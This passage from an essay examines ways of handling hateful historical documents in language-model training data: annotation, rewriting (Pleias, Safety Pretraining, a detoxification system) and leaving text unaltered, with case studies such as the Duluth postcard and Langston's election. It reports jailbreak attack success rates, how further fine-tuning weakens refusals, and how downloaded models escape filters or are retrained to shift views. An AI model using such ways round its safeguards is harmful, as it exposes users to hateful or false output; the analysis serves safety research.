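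That result is discouraging for anyone who wants to use historians' notes in this way, since historians write in the third person and often summarize and explain. But the test measures whether a model acts on a set of values. The researchers didn't test whether a model learns a correct account of what happened, which is the purpose of a historian's note.

Commenting only on harmful documents also worked less well than commenting on both harmful and harmless ones, possibly because the persona then appeared only alongside harmful text. A developer who annotates only propaganda might therefore lose part of the benefit. Pleias's decision to keep Llama's statements that a passage is harmless seems sensible for the same reason.

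The variation most relevant to keeping the documents showed the model the harmful documents and trained it to write the reflections, but not to predict the documents themselves. This model did about as well on the constitution test as an untreated one. Training on the harmful text therefore seems to have contributed something, as supporters of annotation would hope. But this was one run of a small model, and all the scores on the test fell within a narrow range, so I would not base a policy on it.

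### Condemning a claim and correcting it

A content warning or a reflection can be written without establishing whether an accusation is true. A model could learn from either one that it is wrong to say the dealers in the 1923 article hid the grain, without learning that their stores were empty. If a student then asked what had happened to the grain, the model might express disapproval of the accusation without answering the question.

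The instructions for both methods favour judging a document over correcting it. Pleias asks Llama for legal, ethical, philosophical or cultural arguments, and doesn't mention historical evidence. Qwen's constitution has an article on factual accuracy, so Qwen can object to a claim it identifies as false. But its instructions also require it to stick to the text and invent nothing, which makes it hard to bring in evidence from another source, such as a police report. The AI judge grades relevance, specificity, use of the constitution and tone, but doesn't check facts.

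Alan Steinweis argued about the Munich edition that nobody can refute plain abuse, so a note on it can offer only a moral judgement. The accusation about the grain needs a scholarly note, although a model may still learn a false claim from a passage even when a note corrects it.

### What historians' notes would cost

The Munich edition has about 3,500 notes. Hitler's text fills only half of its nearly 2,000 pages, so there are roughly 3.5 notes for each page of his text. The half a million euros that Bavaria first promised comes to about €140 per note.

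Common Corpus contains 926.5 billion tokens of public-domain books, newspapers and Wikisource text, according to a Pleias count quoted in Willison (2024). The estimate below assumes that 1% of this text needs notes, in line with the share of top scores for race in the German sample. It also assumes 500 tokens per page, one hour of work per note and 1,600 working hours per year.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
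|---|---|---|
| Text that needs notes | 1% of 926.5 billion tokens | 9.27 billion tokens |
| Pages | 9.27 billion ÷ 500 | 18.5 million |
| Notes | 18.5 million × 3.5 | 65 million |
| Price per note | €500,000 ÷ 3,500 | €143 |
| Total cost | 65 million × €143 | €9.3 billion |
| Working time | 65 million hours ÷ 1,600 | About 40,000 years |

An hour per note is optimistic. At that rate, one person could have written all the Munich notes in a little over two years, but a team of historians took longer. The grant may also not have covered the full cost. Even so, developers would be unlikely to pay even a tenth of the estimated total.

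Machine-written notes are far cheaper. Qwen took about 13,000 hours of graphics-processor time to write its 51.4 million reflections, or less than a second each. That is about twice the 6,300 hours it took to train the 3-billion-parameter model, but a much larger model would take far more processor time to train, while the notes would take the same amount. At about one reflection per thousand tokens, annotating the 9.27 billion tokens in the table would take roughly 2,300 hours.

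A developer could have historians annotate only the most influential texts. A hundred books at the Munich price would cost €50 million, and software could copy the notes to every version of those books in the corpus. Historians could also write one note for each recurring accusation, such as hoarding, and software could attach it wherever the accusation appears. The hoarding note could explain where the story came from and how often investigators found nothing, but not what the police found in one provincial town in August 1923. A language model asked to fill that gap might invent a police search, and a false scholarly note would be worse than no note.

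## The case for rewriting the documents

Supporters of rewriting want to keep the information that deletion destroys without training a model to produce hateful sentences. Unlike annotation, rewriting removes the accusation from the training text. A model can also rewrite the 1923 article using only the article itself, while a historian needs more than that to write a scholarly note.

### What a rewritten document could keep

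Developers usually cut long documents into pieces before training, so the model may get the tenth page of a pamphlet without the warning note from the first. Rewriting avoids this problem if it makes every sentence harmless by itself.

Like annotation, rewriting also saves public-domain text, which Arnett and colleagues consider too scarce to filter heavily.

There are two quite different ways to rewrite. Pleias tells its model to "mask the problematic nature" of a passage and otherwise change as little as possible. For the 1923 extract, that could produce the version in which townspeople are merely angry with the grain dealers. The alternative is to report what the document claimed. An invented example:

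"In 1923 a provincial newspaper reported that the harvest had failed in three districts and that bread had doubled in price since Easter. It blamed Jewish dealers, offered no evidence, and called on its readers to drive them out."

This version keeps every fact in the extract, including who accused whom, and removes only the newspaper's voice. It is a much better argument for rewriting than the masked version, which hides that anyone blamed Jews.

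### How Safety Pretraining treats harmful pages

The largest published test of rewriting uses something like the second method. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. They first scored the web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (such as hate speech and threats), then treated each page according to its score.

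Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rewrote the pages with scores of 1 to 3. Software picked one of several prompts at random for each page, so a page might become a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and a child. Most of the prompts specify middle-school readers. The prompts require Llama to keep all the main ideas, explain why any sensitive idea is sensitive, and make each sentence safe even out of context. The rewritten pages came to more than 100 billion tokens.

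Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request based on the page and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. Llama then turned such dialogues into short articles with a moral lesson, which the team calls moral education.

The scoring guide gives a 4 for extremist beliefs and conspiracy theories, and a 5 for hate speech or calls to action against a group. The 1923 article would probably get a 5. Llama would then write something like a request for a leaflet against Jewish traders, followed by a refusal, and the article's references to the failed harvest and the price of bread would probably disappear. The team only rephrased milder pages, so its results provide little evidence about rephrasing a fascist pamphlet.

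The researchers also inserted a tag at random positions in harmful text, about one for every twenty tokens, and never in safe text. The model learns to predict the tag where text is harmful. When the finished model answers a question, a program keeps several possible continuations, checks how likely the tag is to come next after each, and discards the half where it is most likely. The team calls this Safe Beam Search. It combines annotation with a control on the model's output, and doesn't involve rewriting.

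### What happened to the attack success rate

Maini and colleagues gave their models harmful requests from four public test sets and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests with which a model complied. After ordinary post-training, which included examples of refusals, almost no attacks succeeded against any of the models. Because even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals, the researchers then trained the models further on school mathematics problems and repeated the test.

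The table shows the results after each additional treatment. The last column gives results on a trivia quiz, which is the closest the paper comes to testing factual memory.

| Pretraining text | Attacks that succeeded | Trivia answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 38.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Plus rephrased pages | 33.6% | 33.0% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | Not given |
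| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Plus tags and Safe Beam Search | About 8% | Not given |

In the second row, the model trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than the untreated model, which weakens the case for removal. Maini and colleagues think this happened because its training data contained no unsafe text, so it hadn't learned how to respond to such text. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

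Rephrasing did about 10 percentage points better than the safe pages alone, but only 5 points better than untreated text. The refusals and moral lessons together brought a further drop of almost 14 points, and the tags and guided search another 12. Most of the improvement therefore came from teaching the model to refuse and from steering its answers. A developer could add refusal dialogues to a corpus without rewriting any historical documents.

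The tag worked much better when the team added it during pretraining. When they added it only during post-training, about 30% of attacks succeeded after the mathematics training. The best model also appears to have trained on tagged harmful pages in their original wording, so its results support annotation as much as rewriting.

The full set of treatments also helped before post-training. The untreated base model completed 44% of harmful prompts, and the treated one completed 11%. The researchers give slightly different accounts of how the treatments affected helpfulness. They acknowledge a modest increase in needless refusals in their introduction, but they found no such increase on 300 harmless requests that sounded risky.

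In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, several of the same researchers trained similar models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on safe pages. With ordinary text generation, the base model that trained only on safe pages throughout was again the least safe, and starting after 20% or 60% generally gave the safest models. With tags and guided search, starting from the beginning of training worked best.

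The models that started later also trained on less rewritten text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. The researchers point out that more rewritten text didn't consistently make a model safer, which suggests timing matters too.

### Whether the models still know about the Holocaust

Maini and colleagues write that their rewritten pages let a model learn about events like the Holocaust "while fully appreciating their tragic consequences". They didn't test this. Their evidence is a set of general benchmarks on subjects such as school science, common sense and arithmetic, and a model could lose every date in the history of the Holocaust with almost no effect on its scores.

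Even the trivia quiz gives little support to the researchers' warning that training only on safe pages risks a serious loss of factual knowledge. The model trained that way answered 34.6% of questions correctly, slightly more than the one that also trained on rephrased pages. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects, all the models scored between 27% and 29%, compared with 25% for guessing.

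In the follow-up, the model with treatments from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe pages. That could mean that rewritten pages preserve facts. But the model whose treatments began after 60% of training scored 5.8%, and these figures are hard to reconcile with the first paper, where rephrasing brought no gain. Neither study compared its models' answers about a particular atrocity with those of a model trained on the original pages.

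### The Duluth postcard

Maini and colleagues print one rewritten page. The original describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to its caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging and a third is on the ground, and such postcards were popular souvenirs. Menu text from an online picture gallery follows.

Llama turned this into a conversation. A child asks about an old postcard that showed "some people hanging from trees", and a parent explains that lynchings are a painful part of the country's history, often connected to racism and "a lack of understanding". The printed part of the conversation omits the place (Duluth, Minnesota), the year (1920), the number of victims and the fact that they were Black. It also leaves out that people bought such postcards as souvenirs, which is perhaps the most revealing fact in the original.

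The trees are made up. The mob hanged the three men from a light pole in the city centre, according to MinnPost's *On June 15, 1920, a Duluth mob lynched three black men* (2019). Dozens of white men then posed with the bodies for the photograph. Llama seems to have described a typical lynching instead of this one.

A historian's note would have added facts missing from the original caption, such as the names of the victims, Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie. The online encyclopedia MNopedia records that the mob acted on an accusation of rape, for which a doctor found no evidence. A grand jury indicted 37 white men, but the courts convicted only three, all of rioting. *Duluth Lynchings* (Burnside, 2019) recounts that a Black man, Max Mason, was convicted over the alleged rape, and that Minnesota pardoned him in 2020, 78 years after his death.

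The caption hardly needed rewriting. It describes a racist object without endorsing it, so it should score 0 on Pleias's scale. Rewriting it damaged historical documentation, the kind of text that supporters of removal want to keep.

### Langston's stolen votes

Pleias's examples come from old newspapers, and one is the gossip column about a Black candidate's hopes of a seat in Congress. The candidate, John Mercer Langston, had run in Virginia in 1888, and the columnist reports his claim that supporters of William Mahone, the state's white Republican leader, "stole votes" from him. Llama's version changes this to "mishandled votes", and the explanation in its list of edits is that this reduces "the tone of accusation".

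The accusation of fraud isn't racial hatred, and it came from the target of the column's racism. "Mishandled" suggests a clerical mistake. Llama also deleted the description of Langston as a Black man, so the reader has to guess why a white party leader might have opposed him.

A worse change affects a sentence in which the columnist sneers, with a slur, that the administration has a talent for "disposing of" Black politicians in a way that pleases white Republicans. The next sentence gives the example of the Army's only Black officer, whom the government has just sent to Haiti. In the rewritten version, the talent is for "addressing the concerns of African American leaders". Llama's list of edits includes the slur but not the change of verb. The rewrite turns a contemptuous remark about getting rid of Black men into praise for listening to them, and a model trained on it would learn something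 false about American politics in 1889.

A scholarly note could add documented facts about the election. The official count gave Langston 12,657 votes and the Democrat, Edward Venable, 13,298, according to the Dictionary of Virginia Biography's *John Mercer Langston*. The House of Representatives' profile, also titled *John Mercer Langston*, describes separate lines for Black and white voters, with Black voters waiting up to three hours. Officials barred Langston's supporters from watching the count, and there were allegations that someone had emptied ballot boxes of his votes. Langston brought extensive evidence of fraud to the House, though the Democrats also accused the Republicans of misconduct.

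On 23 September 1890, the House decided the contest in Langston's favour by 151 votes to 1, with most Democrats staying out of the chamber. He became the first African American to represent Virginia in Congress and served until the following March. The columnist had called it "very safe to say" that he would not occupy the seat in that Congress. Llama left that wrong prediction unchanged, although it softened Langston's complaint.

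### White idleness without white people

The other newspaper passage is about work in the American South after slavery. Its author says that Black people do all the manual labour in the cotton, rice and sugar districts, while white people keep the shops, hold the offices and stand around in town talking politics. Some white people, the author adds, have learned to see manual work as a disgrace. The author concludes that Black workers cannot support both themselves and an equal number of lazy whites who claim to be their superiors.

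Llama replaced "whites" with "landowners" and "blacks" with "laborers". Some of the result is nonsense, such as the claim that all the servants and porters in the cities "are laborers". More importantly, the argument changed from an attack on a racial order in which white people of any class could avoid manual work to a complaint about idle landowners. Llama's list of edits includes removing "racial connotations" and language implying racial superiority, but the author was mocking white claims to superiority.

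The passage does contain a sweeping generalisation about white Southerners and a racial slur, which the paper masks. Llama could have dealt with only the slur, but it followed an instruction to remove racial stereotypes and produced a text that no longer uses race to explain anything, although race was the original's subject. Edits like this across a corpus would remove evidence against racism as well as racist content.

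The rewritten version also corrects scanning errors without listing them. One garbled word was probably "cussedness", meaning stubbornness, and Llama changed it to "laziness". A historian comparing the two versions would struggle to tell which changes were repairs, guesses or censorship.

### A rewriting method from 2026

Llama worked from a prompt alone, whereas the system Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built in *Detoxification for LLM* intervenes while a model is writing. They first trained a small model on hateful text to make it more likely to produce hateful words. A larger model then rewrites a passage, and at each step the software compares the two models' predictions for the next token. It lowers the larger model's scores for the tokens that the small model scores highest relative to the larger one. The more the predictions differ, the more tokens it suppresses and the more strongly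 it does so.

The system produces 18 versions of each passage and picks the one with the highest value of

½(1 − t) + ½s

Here t is the toxicity that a classifier assigns to the new version, from 0 to 1, and s measures how close its meaning is to the original's. Suppose one version has a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.7, and another has 0.4 and 0.9. The first scores 0.80 and the second 0.75, so the system picks the first even though it is less faithful to the original.

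To test the results, the researchers fine-tuned four older models on rewritten hate speech. They then gave each model the beginnings of prejudiced statements and had it write 25 short continuations of each. The table shows the share of statements for which the classifier rated at least one continuation as toxic, along with two measures of what the models lost. Higher perplexity means less fluent text.

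| Model | Toxic continuation | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% → 18% | 17.5 → 21.5 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% → 16% | 7.5 → 18.4 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% → 16% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% → 13% | 10.7 → 25.0 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

These are large reductions in toxicity. The untreated GPT2-XL's figure was 54%, not the 42% given in the abstract, which is the result of the best rival methods. A rewriting prompt alone lowered GPT2-XL's figure only to 48%, but it achieved most of the reduction in the three larger models.

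The experiment differs greatly from rewriting a historical corpus, though. The researchers fine-tuned each finished model on just 640 texts, none longer than 256 tokens. They also didn't fine-tune a comparison model on 640 ordinary harmless texts. Any polite prose might have made the models more polite, so it is unclear how much the rewriting itself contributed.

Shao and colleagues report that the models wrote less varied text, and they warn that rewriting can weaken tone, style, emotional intensity and sarcasm. Those losses would be serious for the Langston column, which expresses its contempt through sarcasm. The researchers relied mainly on automatic measures and did no systematic human evaluation.

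Their sample rewrites show two further problems. One original used a slur for Jews and stated that they were in charge. The rewrite, "the Jews have taken control", removes the slur but keeps the conspiracy theory, in language that a classifier is less likely to flag. The magazine Filmkrant made the same objection to Nazi films with the obvious propaganda cut out. In another sample, a writer who can't stand foreigners becomes one who isn't bothered by them, which reverses the meaning and destroys the evidence of prejudice. Both rewrites came from a system designed to balance politeness against faithfulness.

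### What defenders of rewriting can answer

Many of these failures look fixable. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a current one would be much less likely to write that the porters are labourers. Better prompts would also help. Maini and colleagues found that their early prompts produced over-sanitised text that often left out critical details. They improved the prompts over several rounds, partly by asking GPT-4o what the rewritten versions had missed. The Duluth conversation shows that details were still being lost, but a developer could require rewrites to keep every name, date, place and number, and use software to reject any that don't. That check would have caught the missing "Duluth" and "1920".

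It wouldn't have caught "mishandled votes", because a second model would have to compare the two texts and check whether anyone's actions or motives had changed. A better model also wouldn't help if the instructions were wrong. If it were told to mask what is problematic about a racist column, it would probably do so more smoothly than Llama did, making the fake harder to recognise. Asking for a report of what the column said, as in the second version of the 1923 article, seems better.

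A developer can rewrite a document without destroying the original by storing both versions, labelling them, and training the model only on the new one. Researchers could then check any passage against its source. Llama's own lists of edits aren't reliable enough for this, because one omits the most misleading change in the Langston column. Ordinary software that compares two texts word by word would find every difference with almost no effort. Keeping the original answers archivists' objection to altering a record fairly well, but the model would still learn from the altered text.

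Pleias can also reply that it rewrites only about 1% of its data, the passages with the highest total scores. Its sorting rule might have left both newspaper examples unchanged, since neither seems to combine several kinds of hatred. Rewriting so little would leave most old newspapers intact. But the highest-scoring passages probably include much of the worst propaganda, whose exact wording matters most to historians. The arguments against prejudice that replace purely hateful passages may be useful training text, but they are new documents, so Pleias has in effect deleted the originals.

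## The case for leaving the documents unaltered and guarding the model

A model trained only on a rewritten article can't compare it with the stored original, as a historian could. Supporters of leaving documents unaltered object to notes for a similar reason: anyone who annotates the 1923 article today knows what happened to Europe's Jews afterwards, and a model trained on the note may learn that too. They would rather train on the article as printed and show the warnings to people when they use the model.

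### Why a period model needs the prejudice

The argument is most convincing for historical language models. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out that a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 can't un-know the Holocaust, and that a model trained on modern text has the same problem. They think no prompt can fully remove this hindsight, so they train models only on text from before a chosen date.

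A spelling test in *Wieszcz-XIX* gives them some support. 19th-century Polish print often used the ending -cya where modern Polish has -cja. Given a heading that announced a newspaper extract from 1905 in the old spelling, two modern Polish models still chose the modern ending at least 96% of the time. With four real passages in the old spelling as examples, they chose it 45% and 77% of the time, compared with 3% for the largest historical model. Both modern models are small, and a current frontier model would probably do much better. But an opinion influenced by later events is harder to detect than a modern spelling.

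Scholarly notes contaminate a historical model's training data with later knowledge. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) lists later editors' introductions and footnotes among the ways modern knowledge gets into old text. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of Chinese writing from before 1840. One medical classic in its corpus still contained 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor, which Liu counts as a cleaning error. The Munich edition of *Mein Kampf* would contaminate a German model with a 1930 cutoff in the same way, because its notes describe the Nazi sterilisation law and the stages of the genocide.

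Deleting documents would distort the model differently. Suppose a historian wants to know how readily newspapers in 1900 blamed Jews for a bad harvest. If the articles that did so were removed from the training data, the model's answers would make such blame look rare. Nobody seems to have trained the same historical model with and without the prejudiced articles, so it is hard to say how large the distortion would be.

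### How developers build a historical model

Developers of historical language models first choose a cutoff date for the training text. *A Language Model from 1913* presents TypewriterLM, whose corpus ends in 1913, the last year before the First World War. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 for their model, talkie, because American works published by then are out of copyright. Göttlich and colleagues' Ranke-4B family has models with cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to daily.dev. The 1939 and 1946 models are the most relevant to fascist propaganda, since the other projects stop before Hitler took power.

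Keeping later text out is hard. Catalogues may date all volumes of a journal by the year it began. TypewriterLM could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because of a later volume in such a series. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to detect anachronisms, but some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany still reached talkie. Göttlich explained in *History LLMs* (iamwil, 2025), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, that the Ranke team drops documents from sources with doubtful dates. If a document has several possible dates, the team uses the latest.

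*Wieszcz-XIX* searched for words that suggested a document was from a later period. It excluded all 331 documents containing "Hitler". "Stalin" was not a useful marker because it already appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, and a reference to the year 1989 turned out to be a misread 1289. Including duplicates, *Wieszcz-XIX* excluded 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of the text.

So even these corpora are unaltered only in the sense that nobody selected or edited the text for its opinions. The Polish cleaning software also cut about 16% of the text in most of the scanned documents, largely lines with too few proper words. Tables and price lists lost the most text, so the software was more likely to remove a list of bread prices than a passage accusing the sellers.

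The developers then train the model from scratch, with a vocabulary of word pieces taken from the old text. The Polish models only continue a text, but TypewriterLM and talkie also went through post-training, where modern influence can return. TypewriterLM's example answers could use only words from a particular historical passage, plus common function words such as "the". Talkie learned from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded its answers, which Levine and colleagues admit made it less true to its period. After this process, an earlier, smaller version wrote in lists, like a modern chatbot.

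| Model | Period | Parameters | Training text | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, almost all English-language library books | Weights and datasets public |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1800–1918 | 47, 107 and 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens, mostly Polish periodicals | Weights and corpus public, with terms of use for the weights |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, patents and court cases | Weights public, corpus not released at launch |
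| Ranke-4B | Up to 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Restricted access planned |

The Polish models and talkie have an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, even commercially. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) hoped the team would release the training data later. The plans for Ranke-4B are less clear. SourcePulse's *history-llms* reports that only researchers will get access, while daily.dev reports that the project will publish its data, code and saved versions of the models, with a "responsible access framework" for sensitive content.

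### What the Polish models wrote about Jews in Galicia

Galicia was a province of Austria-Hungary, now split between Poland and Ukraine. *Wieszcz-XIX* prompted the two larger models with a phrase from the period's press, "The Jewish question in Galicia", and both continued it as a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model produced a stock villain, the Jewish tavern-keeper who encourages drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The 349-million-parameter model wrote what looks like a dry report on schools and population, but it put the number of foreign Jews in Galicia at about 700,000 and, three lines later, the province's entire Jewish population at only 82,000.

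One sample from each model can't show that larger models are less hateful. The larger model's text may even be riskier, because it contains no insult and a reader who saw only the first number might believe it.

The prompt also named the topic, so the result shows only that the models can produce such text. To see how often prejudice appears unprompted, the author gave the larger model 2,577 openings from documents that mention no national, ethnic or religious group. The model mentioned such a group in 320 of its continuations (12.4%). The author read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced. That suggests roughly 1% of all continuations are prejudiced, but with so few readings the true figure could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

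The author declined to suppress this output, seeing the prejudice as evidence that the model learned the period's writing unsanitised. The author thinks suppressing it would make the model less useful to historians. The author also calls the output a hazard, but thinks the risk depends mainly on how people access the model. Researchers who download it with its documentation know what to expect, unlike a member of the public using a chat service.

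That position is reasonable if historians can learn something from the model, but some people doubt they can. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter said such a model is evidence of "nothing", and another called the idea "a seance masquerading as science". A third replied that the model offers a way to understand views that once seemed obviously correct, without the influence of later events.

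The invented population figures support the sceptics, since no historian could cite the model as a source on Galicia. It is also unclear whose views the model represents. Almost four fifths of its text came from one library in Kraków, and 94% of the scanned documents are periodical issues. Göttlich and colleagues report a similar warning from a workshop they organised, that historical models depend on which archives survived and were digitised.

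Historians might learn more from measuring a model's predictions than from quoting its prose. Levine and colleagues calculated the probability that talkie, a model with a 1930 training cutoff, assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Events after the cutoff were less probable, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. A historian could use the same method to compare the probabilities a model assigns to "Jewish dealers" and "the railways" as the cause of a food shortage. The model would have to be trained on the original newspapers, prejudice included, but nobody would have to publish what it writes.

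Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* suggests combining historical models to simulate debates and legal cases. These simulations would also need the prejudices of their period, because a simulated trial from 1900 with unprejudiced jurors would teach a historian very little.

### What happens to the guards after a download

The simplest guards are written warnings. *Wieszcz-XIX* has one in its abstract, and the model's weights come with a content statement and terms of use. Levine and colleagues warn in two sentences that talkie reflects the culture and values of its sources and can offend users. Warnings and guardrails are promised for future public releases of TypewriterLM.

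Warnings help researchers who read them, but they are easily separated from the model. *Talkie 1930 13B Instruct*, warshanks's copy of talkie converted for Apple computers, has a description that covers only the conversion and refers readers to another page for everything else. Terms of use are also weak. The Apache licence already allows almost any use, so it is unclear what the terms could forbid, and nobody can see what a user does with the model at home.

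*Wieszcz-XIX* recommends an output filter and visible framing for public chat services. An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. It protects visitors to a website, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it. It may not work very well on the website either. When five current language models judged 301 of the Polish continuations, the share they called prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%, depending on the model. A filter for hatred would also probably pass the false population figures, because they contain nothing hateful.

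Visible framing could be a notice beside every answer explaining that the text imitates the Polish press before 1918 and may invent facts. It would serve roughly the same purpose as the spoken introductions that Germany requires for some Nazi films. This is probably the best guard for honest users, since it warns them about invented facts as well as prejudice. But anyone can copy the answer without the notice, and a made-up column in convincing old spelling could then pass for a real one. Antisemites have used a forgery effectively before, *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*.

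Restricted access is the only safeguard that works before someone downloads the model. It resembles an archive's reading room. A commenter on Hacker News defended the Ranke team's plan as simple prudence. But restricting one model doesn't stop people from building others. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes training a 340-million-parameter model on English text from before 1900 for about $80. The three Polish models cost about $104 in total.

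Ranke-4B is much larger, but still not out of reach. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed:

- Largest Polish model: 349 million × 13.4 billion (two passes over the corpus) ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁸, for about $67
- One Ranke-4B model: 4 billion × 80 billion = 3.2 × 10²⁰, or about 70 times as much

At the same price per computation, one Ranke model would cost around $4,600 to train. Collecting the text would be harder, but if the Zurich team publishes its data and code, others won't have to do it, and withholding the weights would achieve little.

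People can also retrain a model they have downloaded. *talkie-box*, by N8Programs, describes a version of talkie that has slightly more modern preferences and "may adopt the views of a 1930s progressive". Someone else could use similar methods to shift its preferences in the opposite direction.

The harm from this is probably small for now, because anyone who wants antisemitic journalism from 1900 can read the originals for free, and the Polish models can handle only about two pages of text at a time. Larger models would make better forgeries. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

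### Whether the case extends to general assistants

Supporters of leaving a general assistant's corpus unaltered have to argue that the assistant should know about the accusation against the dealers, and that post-training can teach it to treat the accusation as false. They can't appeal to fidelity to the period, because someone who asks a general assistant about bread prices in 1923 hasn't asked it to write like a 1923 newspaper.

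There is some evidence that later training can guard a model without changes to its documents. Such training made one talkie base model into both a general conversation partner and something like a 1930s progressive, so a model's opinions don't depend only on its corpus. Post-training made Maini and colleagues' untreated model refuse almost all harmful requests. In the smaller models of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, it mattered more than notes for resisting jailbreaks. Some experiments also suggest that exposure to hateful text makes a model easier to correct later.

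An assistant's corpus also contains modern histories, which the Polish corpus deliberately excludes. The column about the tavern-keeper is therefore weak evidence of what an assistant trained on the same newspapers would write.

The main weakness is that further training can undo post-training, as it partly did when Maini and colleagues trained that model on school mathematics. A company that keeps its weights private can test for this and repair it, and can also put filters and framing around the model. The guards are therefore most reliable for assistants with private weights, whose users rarely want a period voice, and least reliable for downloadable historical models, where learning the prejudice is most justified.

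Post-training also deals mainly with problems its designers thought of. Examples of refusals may teach an assistant not to write a leaflet against Jewish traders, but they are less likely to stop it from repeating a false claim in sober language. Historians have refuted the famous accusations many times, which may be enough to keep the assistant from repeating them. But if no historian has written about the grain in one provincial town in 1923, the newspaper's version may be the only one the assistant has.

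## Whether hateful documents can be identified and labelled correctly

Removing, annotating or rewriting hateful documents requires software to identify them, while leaving the corpus unaltered does not. If the software misses a hateful pamphlet, the pamphlet stays in the corpus unchanged. If it wrongly flags a survivor's memoir, the developer may delete or rewrite the memoir.

### Why old text is hard to classify

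Before building their own classifier, Celadon, Arnett and colleagues tried an existing one on Common Corpus. That classifier, trained on modern web text, gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. It gave 0.99 to a passage of biblical dietary law that forbids boiling a young goat in its mother's milk, perhaps because of the archaic English. It gave 0.97 to a French text about church bells that contains nothing more hostile than a lawsuit. The inscriptions in the French text are in capital letters and the scan had garbled the accents, and the team found that both tend to raise the score.

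Words also change meaning. Researchers found that "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal in one set of old newspapers. In 19th-century Utah, a "Gentile" was anyone who wasn't a Mormon. When Llama 3.1 labelled an article about votes for women in Utah, it mistook "Gentile" for an insult and gave the article the top score for religious hatred.

Llama also misread an article attacking Catholic convents, in which the writer calls the nuns "inmates" and wants the state to question them out of earshot of their "jailers". Llama took these words literally and described women who want to leave prison. It gave the article a 3 for gender bias because the writer expects the women to marry and have children. The printed comment covers only gender, so Llama may have flagged the anti-Catholicism elsewhere, but mistaking a convent for a prison is a reason to doubt that it did.

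Scanning errors can make a passage almost unreadable. Langlais and colleagues tested every sequence of seven words in an extract from a French newspaper of January 1793 with a language detector, which failed to identify 41% of them as French. Pleias corrects such text with another language model, but Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that this model may rewrite badly damaged pages instead of correcting them, in which case Celadon would score text that the newspaper never printed.

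Language coverage is another gap. Arnett and colleagues trained Celadon on text in nine languages, but Common Corpus also has books and newspapers in others, such as Danish, Swedish, Czech, Serbian and Greek.

Software also cuts newspapers into passages without regard to where articles begin and end. One passage in the Celadon paper starts with remarks about the "dilution" of Osage society by intermarriage, and human annotators gave it a 3 for race because of those remarks. It continues with a story about a horse's grave in California, then reports that 40,000 destitute Jews fleeing persecution in eastern Europe are stranded in Germany. A filter that deleted every passage with a 3 would also delete the report about the refugees.

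### Fifteen passages and two million labels

Celadon is a small model that imitates a larger one. To choose the larger model, Arnett and colleagues compared three language models on 15 passages from old American newspapers that people had scored by hand. They also used these passages to improve the models' instructions. GPT-3.5 tended to score too low, while Claude 3 Haiku scored too high and sometimes refused to answer. They chose Llama 3.1, which labelled two million passages, and trained Celadon on 640,808 of them.

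The extra step is meant to speed up labelling. On one graphics processor, Llama took 205 minutes to label 100,000 passages and Celadon took five. At those rates, scoring just one passage from each of the 517 million documents in Common Corpus would take Llama about two years and Celadon 18 days.

But the results all depend on the 15 passages, and the human scores for them are shaky. A newspaper column that recommends skipping and tennis to keep women slim got a 3 for gender bias, the score meant for overt hatred or persuasive stereotyping. A report of a shop brawl involving four drunken Native Americans got a 0, even though the annotators called the description derogatory and offensive, and another appendix gives the human score as 2. On three other passages, the annotators' comment mentions an outdated word for Chinese people that doesn't appear in the text. This was presumably a copying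 error and didn't affect the scores, but it suggests the comments weren't checked carefully.

The paper reports both Llama's scores and the human scores for only two of the passages. Llama's scores matched the human scores exactly on the article about work in the American South. For the passage about the brawl, Llama gave a 3 for race and a 2 for violence, while the human scores were 0 for both.

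All 15 passages are in English. Llama labelled German, French, Polish and other texts with the same scale, and the team says it couldn't afford to have people verify the labels. So the paper includes no human check of the labels on German texts, though German is the language that matters most for Nazi documents.

### Celadon's errors

Arnett and colleagues tested Celadon on about 133,000 further passages that Llama had labelled. These are the results for race and origin, the category that would cover most fascist propaganda:

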